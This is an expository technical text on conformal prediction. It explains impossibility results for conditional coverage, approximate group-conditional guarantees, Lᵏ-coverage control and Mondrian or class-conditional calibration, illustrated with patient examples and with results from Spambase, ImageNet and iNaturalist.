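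Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied this problem for answers that are either 0 or 1. Let π(x) be the probability that the answer is 1 at input x. Barber considered intervals that contain π(X) with probability at least 1−α for every distribution, where the probability averages over both the data and the new input. This requirement is much weaker than coverage at each input. Even so, for any input distribution without atoms, such an interval must also contain the answer itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1−α, so it cannot be a narrow band around 0.6.

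Here too, samples from different distributions can look the same. If the distribution of inputs has no atoms, no input occurs twice in the sample. Suppose that the answer at every input is a fair coin toss, so that π(x) = 0.5. In a second population, half of the inputs always give 1 and the other half always give 0, in a pattern too fine for any sample to reveal. The data look like fair coin tosses in both cases, but the interval for π(x) has to contain 0.5 in the first population and either 0 or 1, depending on the input, in the second.

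The same reasoning leads to a minimum length. Let f(s) be the probability that the interval contains the number s when all true probabilities are 0.5. We replace the true probability at each input with either s or 1−s, each for half of the inputs. The sample still looks like fair coin tosses, so coverage of the true probability requires

½ f(s) + ½ f(1−s) ≥ 1 − α.

The expected length of the interval is the integral of f(s) from 0 to 1. Pairing each s below ½ with 1−s shows that this integral is at least 1−α. With α = 0.1, the expected length is at least 0.9 out of a possible 1, at every sample size. The user could match this bound by outputting [0, 1] with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise.

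Barber's general bound is smaller when the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1. With α = 0.1, the minimum expected length is 0.83 if the true probability is 70% at every input, 0.5 if it is 90%, and 0.05 if it is 99%. These limits hold at every sample size, however regular the actual distribution is. Barber also constructs a procedure whose expected length approaches the bound whenever the true probabilities can be estimated consistently, so the bound cannot be improved in that case.

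Calibration remains possible in the distribution-free setting, as Barber notes, but it is an average property. A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the cases that receive a forecast of 70% turn out to be 1, and likewise for every other forecast. This can hold when each of those cases has a 70% chance of being 1, but also when seven in ten are certain to be 1 and the rest are certain to be 0.

Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, found a similar limit for numerical answers. They consider intervals for the median answer at the new input, again with coverage averaged over inputs. If such an interval contains the median with probability at least 1−α for every distribution, it must also contain the answer itself with probability at least 1−α whenever the distribution has no atoms. For example, if patients' responses are normally distributed with a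 standard deviation of 3 mmHg, a 90% interval for their median response has an expected length of at least 9.9 mmHg even with a million examples, because that is the shortest length that covers 90% of individual responses. By contrast, some distribution-free intervals for the median of the whole population shrink to zero width as the sample grows.

If an interval contains the answer with probability at least 1−α/2, then it contains the median with probability at least 1−α. When the median lies above the interval, there is at least a 50% chance that the answer is at or above the median, and so outside the interval too. The same is true when the median lies below the interval. Missing the median is therefore at most twice as likely as missing the answer. For example, a doctor can use an ordinary 95% split conformal interval as a 90% interval for the median response of patients with the same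 record.

No comparable method exists for means when answers are unbounded. Medarametla and Candès trace this to a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage, which applies even to the mean of a whole population. Suppose one case in 100,000 has the value 10 million. These cases add 100 to the mean, yet 99% of samples of 1,000 contain none of them. In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) prove the corresponding result for the mean at a new input, which is that an interval with distribution-free coverage of this mean contains any given real number with probability at least 1−α. They therefore limit answers to the range from 0 to 1 in the rest of their work, which makes conditional means at least possible to study.

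### Text prompts as atoms

One objection is that real inputs are rarely continuous. A text prompt is a string of characters, and with a maximum length, only finitely many prompts exist. Every prompt that can occur then has positive probability, which makes it an atom. The same is true of a patient's record once a computer has rounded its measurements. The theorem excludes atoms, so strictly speaking it does not apply to these inputs.

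But the proof depends on inputs that the sample is likely to miss, and a rare atom can be such an input. Suppose that a prompt x has probability p, and change its answer to y in every case. A sample of n examples misses x with probability (1−p)ⁿ, and then the change has no effect on the data. A method with conditional coverage 1−α must therefore satisfy, under the original distribution,

P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ (1−p)ⁿ − α

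for every possible answer y. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the set contains each wrong answer with probability at least 89% if the prompt has probability 0.00001, and at least 27% if it has probability 0.001. For unbounded numerical answers, the expected length is infinite whenever the right side is positive. With these values of n and α, that applies to every prompt rarer than about 1 in 435.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) also extends Vovk's theorem to discrete inputs. The extension requires the input distribution to be sufficiently close to non-atomic, at a level that scales as 1/n, because some inputs are then unlikely to appear in the sample. Whether the limit applies to an input therefore depends on how its probability p compares with 1/n. If thousands of users type a standard question in the same words, the calibration set can contain many copies of it.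 For a long prompt that describes one person's circumstances, the expected number of copies, np, may be close to zero for any feasible calibration set.

Lee and Barber study the range between discrete and continuous inputs, but for the different task of constructing an interval for the mean answer, with coverage averaged over inputs. They define the effective support size M as the smallest number of distinct inputs that together account for most of the probability. A distribution can allow billions of combinations of characteristics and still have a small M if most of those combinations almost never occur.

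Their results change around M = n². A sample of n examples contains about n²/2 pairs. If M inputs are equally likely, the two examples in a pair share an input with probability 1/M, so the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2M). When M is far above n², the sample probably contains no matches, and the data behave as if the inputs were continuous. The average length of the interval then stays above a fixed positive value if the answers are noisy. When M is far below n², the shortest possible length is of the order of M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), which shrinks as n grows.

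The length can shrink even when M is larger than n and most inputs never appear in the sample. With 10,000 examples and a million equally likely inputs, about 50 pairs of examples share an input. Differences between answers to the same input can be used to separate noise from errors in a model's estimate of the mean. Lee and Barber's method starts with such a model and uses the repeated inputs to estimate its average squared error. It then puts an interval of the same half-width around every prediction, cut off at 0 and 1. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the interval becomes wider.

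These results offer limited help to someone with an unusual prompt. The rate describes how the length shrinks as n grows, but the method's constants are large. With 100,000 examples, a million equally likely inputs and α = 0.1, its formula gives a half-width above 1, so the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1 even if the model is exactly right. The guarantee also averages over inputs, so repeated prompts can provide evidence about the model's average error but not about its error at a prompt absent from the sample. If the interval had to contain the mean at that prompt, the bound for rare atoms would apply again, because changing every answer there to y also changes the mean to y.

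## Why ignoring small groups does not remove the obstacle

If a doctor asks for good coverage only in groups that make up at least 10% of all patients, a method that guarantees it still has to widen its intervals about as much as if it aimed for a much higher average coverage. This request does exclude the groups used in the proof that no useful method covers every input, which are so small that the sample probably contains none of their members. A sample of 1,000 contains about 100 patients from a group that makes up 10%, so it is unlikely to miss any one group this large. But infinitely many groups are this large, and the method has to guarantee coverage in all of them.

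Barber and colleagues call this requirement approximate conditional coverage with tolerance δ. A method satisfies it if

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G ) ≥ 1 − α

for every data distribution and every set G of inputs with probability at least δ. The probability averages over the data, over the inputs in G and over their answers. G does not have to be a group that anyone would name, such as women over sixty. Any set of inputs counts, however scattered.

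With δ = 1, the only groups that qualify contain almost every input, so the requirement is marginal coverage. At the other extreme, a method that satisfies the requirement for every δ > 0 has conditional coverage, because if coverage were below 1−α at inputs with positive total probability, those inputs would form a group with coverage below 1−α.

### Aiming for a higher average

A simple way to meet the requirement is to use any method with marginal coverage 1−αδ. The proof is the same as the one that limits how many inputs can be badly covered. A group with probability at least δ and miscoverage t contributes at least δt to the average miscoverage, which is at most αδ, so t is at most α. The level 1−αδ allows for the worst case, in which all the errors fall on a single group of probability δ. To get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, the doctor runs split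 conformal prediction at 99.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration examples. For groups as small as 1%, the level is 99.95% and the minimum is 1,999 examples.

The steady and variable patients each make up half of the population, so the doctor can set δ = 0.5 and aim for 95% marginal coverage. This raises the half-width from 3.85 to 4.93 mmHg and coverage of the variable patients from 80% to 90%. The steady patients get the same half-width, although 1.64 mmHg would be enough for them.

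Barber and colleagues also describe a family of variations on this method, one for each constant c between 0 and 1. Each variation starts with a method that has marginal coverage 1−cαδ, outputs its prediction set with probability (1−α)/(1−cα), and outputs the empty set otherwise. By the argument above, the initial set covers at least 1−cα of the cases in any group of size δ. Multiplying by the probability of outputting that set shows that coverage in the group is at least 1−α. Setting c = 1 gives the simple method, and setting c = 0 gives the coin toss that outputs either every possible answer or none. Compared with c = 1, values in between make the non-empty sets longer but output them less often, which can reduce the average length.

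### The lower limit on length

The main theorem of Barber and colleagues compares every possible method with this family. Let L_P(1−t) be the shortest average length of any prediction sets that have marginal coverage 1−t under one particular distribution P. Someone who knew P could construct such sets, and they would not need to work for any other distribution. If a method has approximate conditional coverage with tolerance δ, and the input distribution under P has no atoms, then

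E[ length of C(Xₙ₊₁) ] ≥ the smallest value, over c from 0 to 1, of (1−α)/(1−cα) · L_P(1−cαδ).

The expression on the right is the average length the procedure with constant c would have if it could start from the ideal sets for P. Split conformal prediction can come close to these sets with a good model, a suitable score and enough data. Therefore, no distribution-free method does essentially better than aiming for higher average coverage and, where it helps, sometimes outputting an empty set.

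The word "essentially" matters when the score is poor. For the steady and variable patients with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the minimum occurs at c = 1 and gives an average half-width of 3.79 mmHg. The simple method with the residual score gives 4.93 mmHg, so a score that reflects the two noise levels could shorten the intervals by up to about a quarter. Separate intervals with the two correct widths average only 3.29 mmHg and already have 90% coverage in every group. The 3.79 mmHg intervals are longer because their guarantee must also hold for all other distributions.

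### Why rare answers matter

The proof first shows that the method must cover unusual answers as well as unusual inputs. Let B be any set of input–answer pairs with probability at least δ. A method with approximate conditional coverage must then also satisfy

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) ∈ B ) ≥ 1 − α.

With δ = 0.1, B could be the tenth of patients whose responses turn out furthest from the model's predictions. The interval must contain the true response for most of these patients too, although the doctor cannot identify them in advance.

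This stronger property follows only because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including those in which each input has one fixed answer. Good coverage under a single distribution does not imply it. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues consider normal noise with standard deviation 1 and intervals that extend 1.96 on either side of the true average. These intervals have 95% coverage at every input, but they never cover answers more than 1.96 from the average, which make up the other 5% of cases.

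1. Draw a long list of M pairs from P. Since the input distribution has no atoms, all inputs on the list are different, and each has a single answer.
2. Treat this list as a new population, and draw n+1 examples from it at random with replacement. The inputs whose pairs belong to B now form an ordinary group of inputs. If P(B) is greater than δ and M is large, this group almost certainly makes up at least a share δ of the list, so the guarantee applies to it. The method therefore covers at least 1−α of the cases in B.
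3. Unless some pair appears twice, the n+1 examples look exactly like independent draws from P. The probability of a repetition is at most n(n+1)/(2M), which is 0.05% for n = 1,000 and a list of one billion pairs. Since M can be as large as we like, the same coverage must hold under P. A limiting argument extends this to sets B with probability exactly δ.

The result also holds for classification. If at least a fraction δ of patients have a disease, B can be the set of those patients, and the prediction set must contain the disease for at least a fraction 1−α of them.

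When the output at each input is practically the same for every data set, a short argument leads from rare answers to long intervals. Let m be the share of all cases that the method misses. If m were δ or more, B could be the set of missed cases, where coverage would be zero instead of the required 1−α. So m is less than δ, and we can enlarge the set of missed cases until its probability is exactly δ. Coverage in this larger set is 1 − m/δ, which must be at least 1−α, so m ≤ αδ. The method therefore has marginal coverage of at least 1−αδ under P, and its average length is at least L_P(1−αδ). For methods whose output varies with the data or with a coin toss, Barber and colleagues average over this variation and use the convexity of L_P to get the general formula with c.

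### The cost for different kinds of noise

Suppose the noise is normal with the same standard deviation σ at every input. The shortest interval with coverage 1−t extends z standard deviations on either side of the average, where z is the 1−t/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, so L_P(1−t) = 2zσ. For 95% coverage, z is 1.96. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the interval must cover 99.5%, so z rises to 2.81 and the interval is 43% wider than at 95%. With δ = 0.01, it must cover 99.95%, so z rises to 3.48 and the interval is 78% wider than at 95%.

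The interval has to widen more when extreme answers are more common. The table shows how much wider the ideal interval has to be than an ordinary 95% interval for two distributions with heavier tails. In all six cases the smallest value in the theorem occurs at c = 1, so the figures are lower limits for any distribution-free method.

| Noise | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43% | 78% |
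| Laplace (exponential tails) | 77% | 154% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 134% | 413% |

The interval has to be wide enough that errors exceed it with probability only αδ. If errors are normally distributed, making this probability ten times smaller widens the interval only slightly, because the probability of an error falls very quickly with its size. If the probability of an error larger than s is instead proportional to 1/sᵃ, the same reduction multiplies the width by 10^(1/a), which is about 2.2 for a = 3.

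Bounded noise illustrates the role of c. If the noise is uniform, the shortest 95% interval covers 95% of the noise's range, and the theorem gives the same length for approximate conditional coverage, however small δ is. This minimum length occurs at c = 0. A user can nearly achieve it by giving about 95% of patients an interval that contains almost every possible answer and giving the rest an empty set. The average length is then no greater than that of the usual 95% interval, but the patients with empty sets learn nothing.

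Barber and colleagues describe intervals at the level 1−αδ as extremely wide in general. That description seems too strong for normal noise and δ = 0.1, where the intervals are 43% wider and a doctor might accept the extra width in return for the guarantee. But every patient gets the wider interval, even when the model is equally accurate for everyone and ordinary intervals would already cover 95% of every group.

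### Restricting which groups count

The proof relies on groups that consist of exactly the inputs with unusual answers. A guarantee for a restricted collection of groups may exclude such groups. The collection might contain a few named categories of patients, or all balls, where a ball is the set of inputs within some distance of a centre. Barber and colleagues construct an algorithm that works for any collection that includes the set of all inputs as one of its groups. Given a trained model f, the residual score and n calibration examples, the algorithm has four steps.

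1. For each set G in the collection, count the calibration inputs N(G) that lie in it.
2. Keep the sets for which N(G) ≥ δn · (1 − √(2 ln n / (δn))).
3. For each set that remains, take the ⌈(1 − α + 1/n)(N(G) + 1)⌉-th smallest score among its calibration examples as its threshold q(G).
4. For a new input x, let q(x) be the largest threshold of any remaining set that contains x, and output the interval f(x) ± q(x).

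The cut-off in step 2 is lower than δn because a set with probability δ can by chance contain fewer than δn calibration inputs. The algorithm wrongly discards a set with this probability at most 1/n of the time. If it keeps the set, the new score exceeds q(G) with probability at most α − 1/n, by the usual ranking argument among the examples in G. Using the largest threshold can only widen the interval, so the total miscoverage in G is at most α.

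Because the algorithm takes the largest threshold, it can widen ordinary intervals but not narrow them. Suppose the groups are steady patients, variable patients and all patients, with α = 0.1 and a large calibration set. Variable patients get a half-width of 4.93 mmHg from their own group. Steady patients get 3.85 mmHg from the group of all patients, although their own group requires only 1.64 mmHg. The average half-width is 4.39 mmHg, which is less than the simple method's 4.93 mmHg but well above the 3.29 mmHg from calibrating the steady and variable groups separately.

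With a larger collection, the algorithm can perform worse than the simple method. If the collection contains all balls, and n = 2,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Step 2 keeps every ball that contains at least three calibration inputs. Around any patient we can draw a ball that contains just the three nearest calibration patients. Its threshold would be the fourth smallest of three scores, which is infinite by convention, so every patient gets an infinite interval. The simple method has the same guarantee and gives finite intervals with these 2,000 examples. The ball algorithm needs about 4,700 to avoid this problem. Barber and colleagues also leave open how to compute the largest threshold efficiently when the collection is infinite.

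### How rich the collection can be

The *VC dimension* (Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension) of a collection of sets is a standard measure of how rich the collection is. A collection shatters a finite set of points if, for every subset of these points, some set in the collection contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the collection shatters. For example, discs in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on a line, but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Balls in d-dimensional space have VC dimension d+1.

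The lower limit on length uses a stricter version, the almost-everywhere VC dimension, which is the largest m for which the collection shatters almost every choice of m points. For balls, it is also d+1. Barber and colleagues prove that if this dimension is at least 2n+2, restricting the groups to this collection does not reduce the lower limit. They assume that inputs have a continuous distribution and that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data, as conformal guarantees usually do.

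The number 2n+2 comes from modifying the proof about rare answers. The list now has n+1 pairs from B and n+1 pairs from outside it, and we draw the n+1 examples from it without repetition. If the collection shatters all 2n+2 inputs, one of its sets contains exactly the inputs whose pairs are in B, and the guarantee for this set gives the same conclusion as before. Drawing without repetition makes the examples exchangeable but not independent. For a guarantee that only has to hold for independent draws, Barber and colleagues prove a similar result only when the almost-everywhere VC dimension is much larger than n².

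Suppose each input is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the trained model is fixed, and there are n = 2,000 calibration examples. Balls in this space have VC dimension 4,097, which exceeds 2n+2 = 4,002. A distribution-free guarantee for all balls with probability at least δ, in its exchangeable form, therefore requires prediction sets as large as a guarantee for all groups with probability at least δ. In this space, a flat boundary can separate almost any 4,002 points in every possible way, and the surface of a very large ball is nearly flat. Some balls therefore contain very dissimilar inputs, so requiring coverage in every ball is much stronger than requiring it among an input's close neighbours.

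This example assumes that inputs are continuously distributed over all 4,096 dimensions. There are only finitely many texts of limited length, so the vectors a model computes from them have a discrete distribution, and the theorem does not strictly apply. The vectors may also lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions. If the subspace has k dimensions, balls can shatter at most k+1 of the vectors, meaning separate them in every possible way. However, the proof only requires that balls can shatter the sampled inputs, so the obstacle may remain when the sampled texts are all different and their vectors are spread over most dimensions.

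For simpler collections, whose VC dimension V is well below δn/ln²n, the algorithm's interval is, with high probability, close to an ideal interval that uses the true quantiles of the model's errors instead of estimates. At each input, the ideal interval takes the largest 1−α quantile over all sets in the collection that contain the input and have probability at least δ. The two intervals' values of α differ by order √(V ln²n/(δn)), and their values of δ differ by order √(V ln²n/n). Under the conditions that make ordinary split conformal intervals approach the ideal ones, such as noise that does not depend on the input, this algorithm's intervals approach them too. The 43% increase for normal noise then disappears as the amount of data grows.

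The required sample sizes can be very large. Barber and colleagues do not specify the constants in this result, but V has to be well below δn/ln²n, so the required n is larger than the value at which the two are equal. With δ = 0.1 and balls in three dimensions, V is 4 and the two are equal at about 2,400 calibration examples. With 4,096 dimensions, they are equal at about 11 million. The negative result for 4,096 dimensions applies up to 2,047 calibration examples, and neither result settles what is possible between there and many millions.

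### Allowing poor coverage in a few neighbourhoods

All the guarantees so far require good coverage in every group of some collection. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, instead limit how often miscoverage is high and by how much. Let a(x) be the miscoverage at input x with the data held fixed. Its Lᵏ norm is

( E[ a(X)ᵏ ] )^(1/k),

and the basic idea is to require this norm to be at most α. For k = 1 this is a bound on average miscoverage. As k increases, high values of a(x) count for more, and the norm approaches the largest miscoverage at any input. For k = 2, the mean of a(X)² equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so a method with uneven coverage has to compensate with a lower average miscoverage.

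When inputs are continuous, this target is hard to reach for k ≥ 2. Estimating the square of a probability requires two answers at the same input, and the data contain only one. Lee and Ren therefore replace a(x) with an average over a neighbourhood. A function f assigns weights to inputs, for example a bell-shaped curve around some centre, and the weighted miscoverage is

ā(f) = E[ f(X) a(X) ] / E[ f(X) ].

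The user draws f at random from a distribution of their choice, for example by centring the curve on a randomly chosen patient. The guarantee is then E[ ā(f)ᵏ ] ≤ αᵏ, averaged over both the data and the random choice of f. The exact theorem replaces E[f(X)] with an estimate from the training data.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that ā(f) is at least ε is at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, at most 25% of neighbourhoods, counted over repeated data sets, have a miscoverage of 20% or more. The limit is 12.5% for k = 3, whereas marginal coverage alone gives a limit of 50%. The user does not learn which neighbourhoods have poor coverage.

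For k = 2, the algorithm divides the calibration examples into pairs and draws a separate function f for each pair. The probability that both members of a pair miss, weighted by f, is ā(f)². The algorithm therefore chooses the lowest threshold at which the weighted share of pairs with two misses, plus a correction for the unseen case, is at most α². It uses this threshold for every input, so interval widths vary only if the score makes them vary.

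In the example of steady and variable patients, using the method with the residual score again widens everyone's interval. Suppose that each neighbourhood contains patients of only one type, that both types are equally likely, and that α = 0.1. In a large sample, the half-width for k = 2 is about 4.41 mmHg, which raises coverage of the variable patients from 80% to 86%. For k = 3 the half-width is 4.59 mmHg, and as k increases it approaches the 4.93 mmHg that gives the variable patients 90% coverage.

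Unlike aiming for 1−αδ everywhere, the L² condition widens intervals by an amount that depends on how uneven coverage is. If miscoverage is the same at every input, the condition holds with miscoverage close to α, so in a large sample the intervals are hardly wider than ordinary ones. Lee and Ren show this in a simulation with 2,000 calibration examples and α = 0.2, where the noise has standard deviation 1 for inputs between 0 and 8 and 5 for inputs between 8 and 10. With a residual score, ordinary split conformal prediction has high miscoverage for some inputs, probably those above 8, and the L² method lowers it by widening all intervals. With a score built from estimated quantiles, which adapts to the noise, the two methods produce similar intervals.

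In a second simulation, with ten input variables, the L² norm of the weighted miscoverage stays close to its target, and the norm of the miscoverage at individual inputs is also approximately controlled. However, the neighbourhoods are very broad. Each variable ranges from 0 to 5, and even at the smallest bandwidth, which is 5, an input at a distance of 5 from the centre has 61% of the maximum weight. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the guarantee for neighbourhoods of very similar inputs.

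Lee and Ren also predict the number of growth rings of abalones, a kind of shellfish, from their sex and physical measurements. With 2,000 calibration examples and α set to 0.1 or 0.2, estimated miscoverage is at or below α in almost all neighbourhoods for the L² method, but not for ordinary split conformal prediction. These estimates come from one division of the data, with 500 test examples. Both methods use the same score with a single threshold, so a higher threshold lowers miscoverage everywhere. Lee and Ren caution that any more conservative method can appear to have better conditional coverage in such comparisons.

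The sample size needed for a finite threshold rises quickly with k. The algorithm divides the data into groups of k examples and needs at least 1/αᵏ groups, even with equal weights. For α = 0.1, this means 200 calibration examples for k = 2, 3,000 for k = 3 and 500,000 for k = 5. Narrow neighbourhoods increase these numbers, because the k examples in a group rarely all fall inside one. If each neighbourhood contains 10% of the inputs and gives them equal weight, k = 2 already needs about 20,000 examples. By comparison, 99 examples are enough for finite intervals with 99% marginal coverage. Those intervals guarantee 90% coverage, averaged over data sets, in every group containing 10% of the inputs. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most practical problems.

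## Coverage within separate groups fixed in advance

If a doctor names a few non-overlapping groups of patients in advance, *Mondrian conformal prediction* can guarantee coverage in each group without the extra width that a guarantee for every large group requires. It sorts examples into categories and computes a separate threshold for each one. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, trace it to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003. The method is named after the painter Piet Mondrian because the categories divide the space of examples like the grids in his paintings.

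### One threshold for each category

A fixed function κ assigns every pair (x, y) of an input and an answer to exactly one category. To decide whether a candidate answer y belongs in the prediction set for a new input x, the method uses only the calibration examples in the category κ(x, y). If there are m of them, it computes

p(y) = (1 + the number of these m examples with a score of at least s(x, y)) / (m+1)

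and keeps y if p(y) > α. This is the same as using the ⌈(1−α)(m+1)⌉-th smallest score in the category as the threshold. The guarantee is

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | κ(Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) = k ) ≥ 1 − α for every category k.

The rank argument still works because the scores within each category are also exchangeable. Suppose the categories are men and women, and 60 of the 100 calibration patients are women, as is the new patient. Reordering only the 61 women leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged and moves no one to a different category. If there are no ties, the new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 61 among the women's scores. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 55th smallest of the 60 calibration scores for women, so coverage is 55/61, or about 90.2%. The number of women in the calibration set is random, but coverage is at least 90% for every possible number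 and therefore also on average.

Vovk allows the categories to depend on the training data, but they must not depend on the calibration scores. A user who drew the category boundaries around patients with large calibration scores would treat those patients differently from the new patient. The target coverage can also differ between categories, which is useful when some errors are more serious than others.

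With plenty of data, separate calibration gives steady patients a half-width of 1.64 mmHg and variable patients one of 4.93 mmHg, which are the values each type needs for 90% coverage. It works less well for the patients over eighty, because the model overestimates the drug's effect on them by about 20 mmHg. With the residual score, their interval extends more than 20 mmHg on each side of the prediction, and the true effect lies near its lower end. *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant that calibrates the two ends separately, each with an error rate of α/2. In this example, it would move the interval down by about 20 mmHg and make it much shorter.

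### Categories of inputs and categories of labels

When categories depend only on the input, the doctor knows the new patient's category and needs only that category's threshold. The guarantee is useful to anyone who knows their group. For example, a woman learns that, on average over calibration sets, at least 90% of the intervals for women contain the true answer.

When each label is its own category, the new patient's category is unknown. The method therefore compares every candidate label y with that label's own threshold q(y):

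C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q(y) }.

This gives *label-conditional coverage*. Among patients with a given disease, a share of at least 1−α receive a prediction set that includes it. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that reads head CT images and never lists a haemorrhage, which label-conditional coverage rules out.

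The guarantee does not show how safely a patient can ignore a disease that the set omits. Suppose that 1% of patients have the disease and that the sets omit it for 10% of those who have it, or 0.1% of all patients. The same guarantee holds whether the sets omit the disease for half of all patients, in which case 0.2% of those patients have it, or for only 1% of all patients, in which case 10% do.

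With two labels, the guarantee controls the two kinds of error separately. For example, a spam filter might mark a message as spam only when the p-value for "legitimate" is at most 0.01. On average, it then wrongly marks at most 1% of legitimate messages. The filter needs at least 99 legitimate calibration messages, because with fewer the p-value always exceeds 0.01 and the filter marks nothing.

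Ding and colleagues also consider label-conditional coverage more natural than input-conditional coverage when the input determines the label. A picture of a dog always has the label "dog", so a given prediction set for that picture either contains that label or doesn't.

### The Spambase experiment

Vovk also tried separate thresholds in his spam experiment. He used 999 of the 4,601 messages in the Spambase collection for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a target error rate of 5%. A model of many small decision trees estimated the log-odds that a message was spam. The score was this estimate, with its sign reversed for the label "spam". The table gives average percentages over the eight random splits, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

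| | One threshold | Separate thresholds by label |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Errors, legitimate email | 3.64% (2.26–5.02) | 5.10% (3.73–6.92) |
| Errors, spam | 9.06% (6.53–11.69) | 5.15% (2.86–7.92) |
| Sets with both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |
| Empty sets | 0.95% | 0.33% |

With a single threshold, the error rate was higher for spam than for legitimate email in every run. Separate thresholds made the two average error rates almost equal and hardly enlarged the prediction sets. Vovk notes that the model's own error rate happened to be close to 5%, so nearly all sets contained exactly one label.

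The error rate for spam still varied between runs, from 2.86% to 7.92% over eight runs. This range is not surprising given the sample sizes. The averages imply that about 39% of the messages were spam, or roughly 390 in each calibration set and each test set. Each of these samples contributes a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points to the error rate for spam, or 1.6 points combined.

The single threshold also gave a higher error rate for messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than for those with many (2.86%). Vovk calls this somewhat counter-intuitive, since many dollar signs suggest spam and spam had more errors. The likely explanation is that spam full of dollar signs is easy to recognize, while the spam that the model misses looks like ordinary email. Separate thresholds for the two labels do not guarantee coverage within the groups with few and many dollar signs unless the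 user makes those groups categories as well.

### How many examples each category needs

Each category now needs enough calibration examples for a finite threshold, at least 9 at α = 0.1 and 99 at α = 0.01, so a rare category can require a large calibration set. If a group makes up 1% of patients, the doctor needs about 1,440 randomly chosen calibration patients for a 95% chance of including at least nine from that group.

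If a group of inputs has too few calibration examples, its prediction sets contain every possible label, but the sets for other groups are unaffected. When the categories are labels instead, a label with too few examples has an infinite threshold, so it appears in the prediction set for every input.

A finite threshold can still be unreliable. With the calibration data held fixed, coverage in a category with m calibration examples follows the same Beta distribution as overall coverage, with m in place of n. Ding and colleagues calculate that with m = 10 and α = 0.1, coverage has about a 10.7% chance of being below 80%. Among 1,000 such categories, we would expect about 107 to have coverage that low, even though the guarantee holds for each category on average over calibration sets. With m = 100, the standard deviation of coverage is 3 percentage points, and coverage has about a 5.5% chance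 of being below 85%. Vovk advises against letting a typical category have fewer than about 100 examples.

### Many rare classes

Ding and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 89.8% overall, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. Using a separate threshold for each class would correct this, but few applications have 100 calibration examples for each of 1,000 classes.

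Their solution is to pool classes with similar scores.

1. Set aside part of the calibration set for forming clusters.
2. Describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, at the levels 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1−α.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and give more weight to classes with more examples.
4. Use the remaining calibration examples to compute one threshold per cluster, and apply it to every class in that cluster.

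Classes with too few examples for step 2 share a threshold computed from all the remaining calibration examples.

The method guarantees coverage of 1−α on average within each cluster. It also guarantees coverage of at least 1−α−ε for each class in a cluster if the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in that cluster differ by at most ε at every point. Users cannot confirm that ε is small when data are scarce. With 20 examples from a class, a standard 95% confidence band for its cumulative score distribution extends about 0.30 in each direction. The evidence for good coverage in individual classes therefore comes mainly from experiments.

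The next table gives results for ImageNet with α = 0.1 and a score of one minus the model's probability for the label. In each cell, the first number is the average distance of class coverage from 90%, in percentage points, and the second is the average number of labels in a set.

| Calibration examples per class | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 354.4 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
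| 20 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.4 / 23.0 | 3.9 / 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 / 1.9 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 3.1 / 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 |

The numbers of examples are averages over classes. When the average is ten, random sampling leaves about a third of the classes with fewer than nine examples, and every prediction set includes all of these classes. They account for most of the 354 labels. The 7.7 points also include much coverage above 90%, because these classes are always covered and the measure counts both excess coverage and shortfalls.

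Clustering helps most when classes differ greatly in frequency. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs in 663 families, prediction sets averaged 148.7 labels with separate thresholds and 3.7 with clusters, given an average of 50 examples per class. Class coverage differed from the 90% target by almost the same amount on average, 5.8 points with separate thresholds and 5.7 with clusters.

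A score designed to even out coverage across inputs can have a similar effect without clusters. On ImageNet, using this score with a single threshold reduced the average distance to about 2.6 points, but the sets contained about 26 labels.

Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, and clusters when the average is between 20 and 75. Above an average of 75, separate thresholds also work well if the classes are balanced. Once the rarest class has about 100 examples, separate thresholds are a good choice even if the classes are unbalanced. These boundaries come from their own experiments and depend on the data and the score. Another option is to group classes by a known hierarchy, such as a biological taxonomy. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concludes that clustering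 by scores suits conformal prediction better, while a hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process.

### Who chooses the groups

The guarantee covers only the categories someone has chosen, and the method does not determine which ones matter. Zeni and colleagues connect this choice with the old "problem of the reference class" in statistics. Large categories give enough data for reliable thresholds, but small, homogeneous ones make the guarantee more specific to each member. Zeni and colleagues also report a suggestion to start without categories and, as data accumulate, to separate the labels first and later divide the inputs into clusters too.

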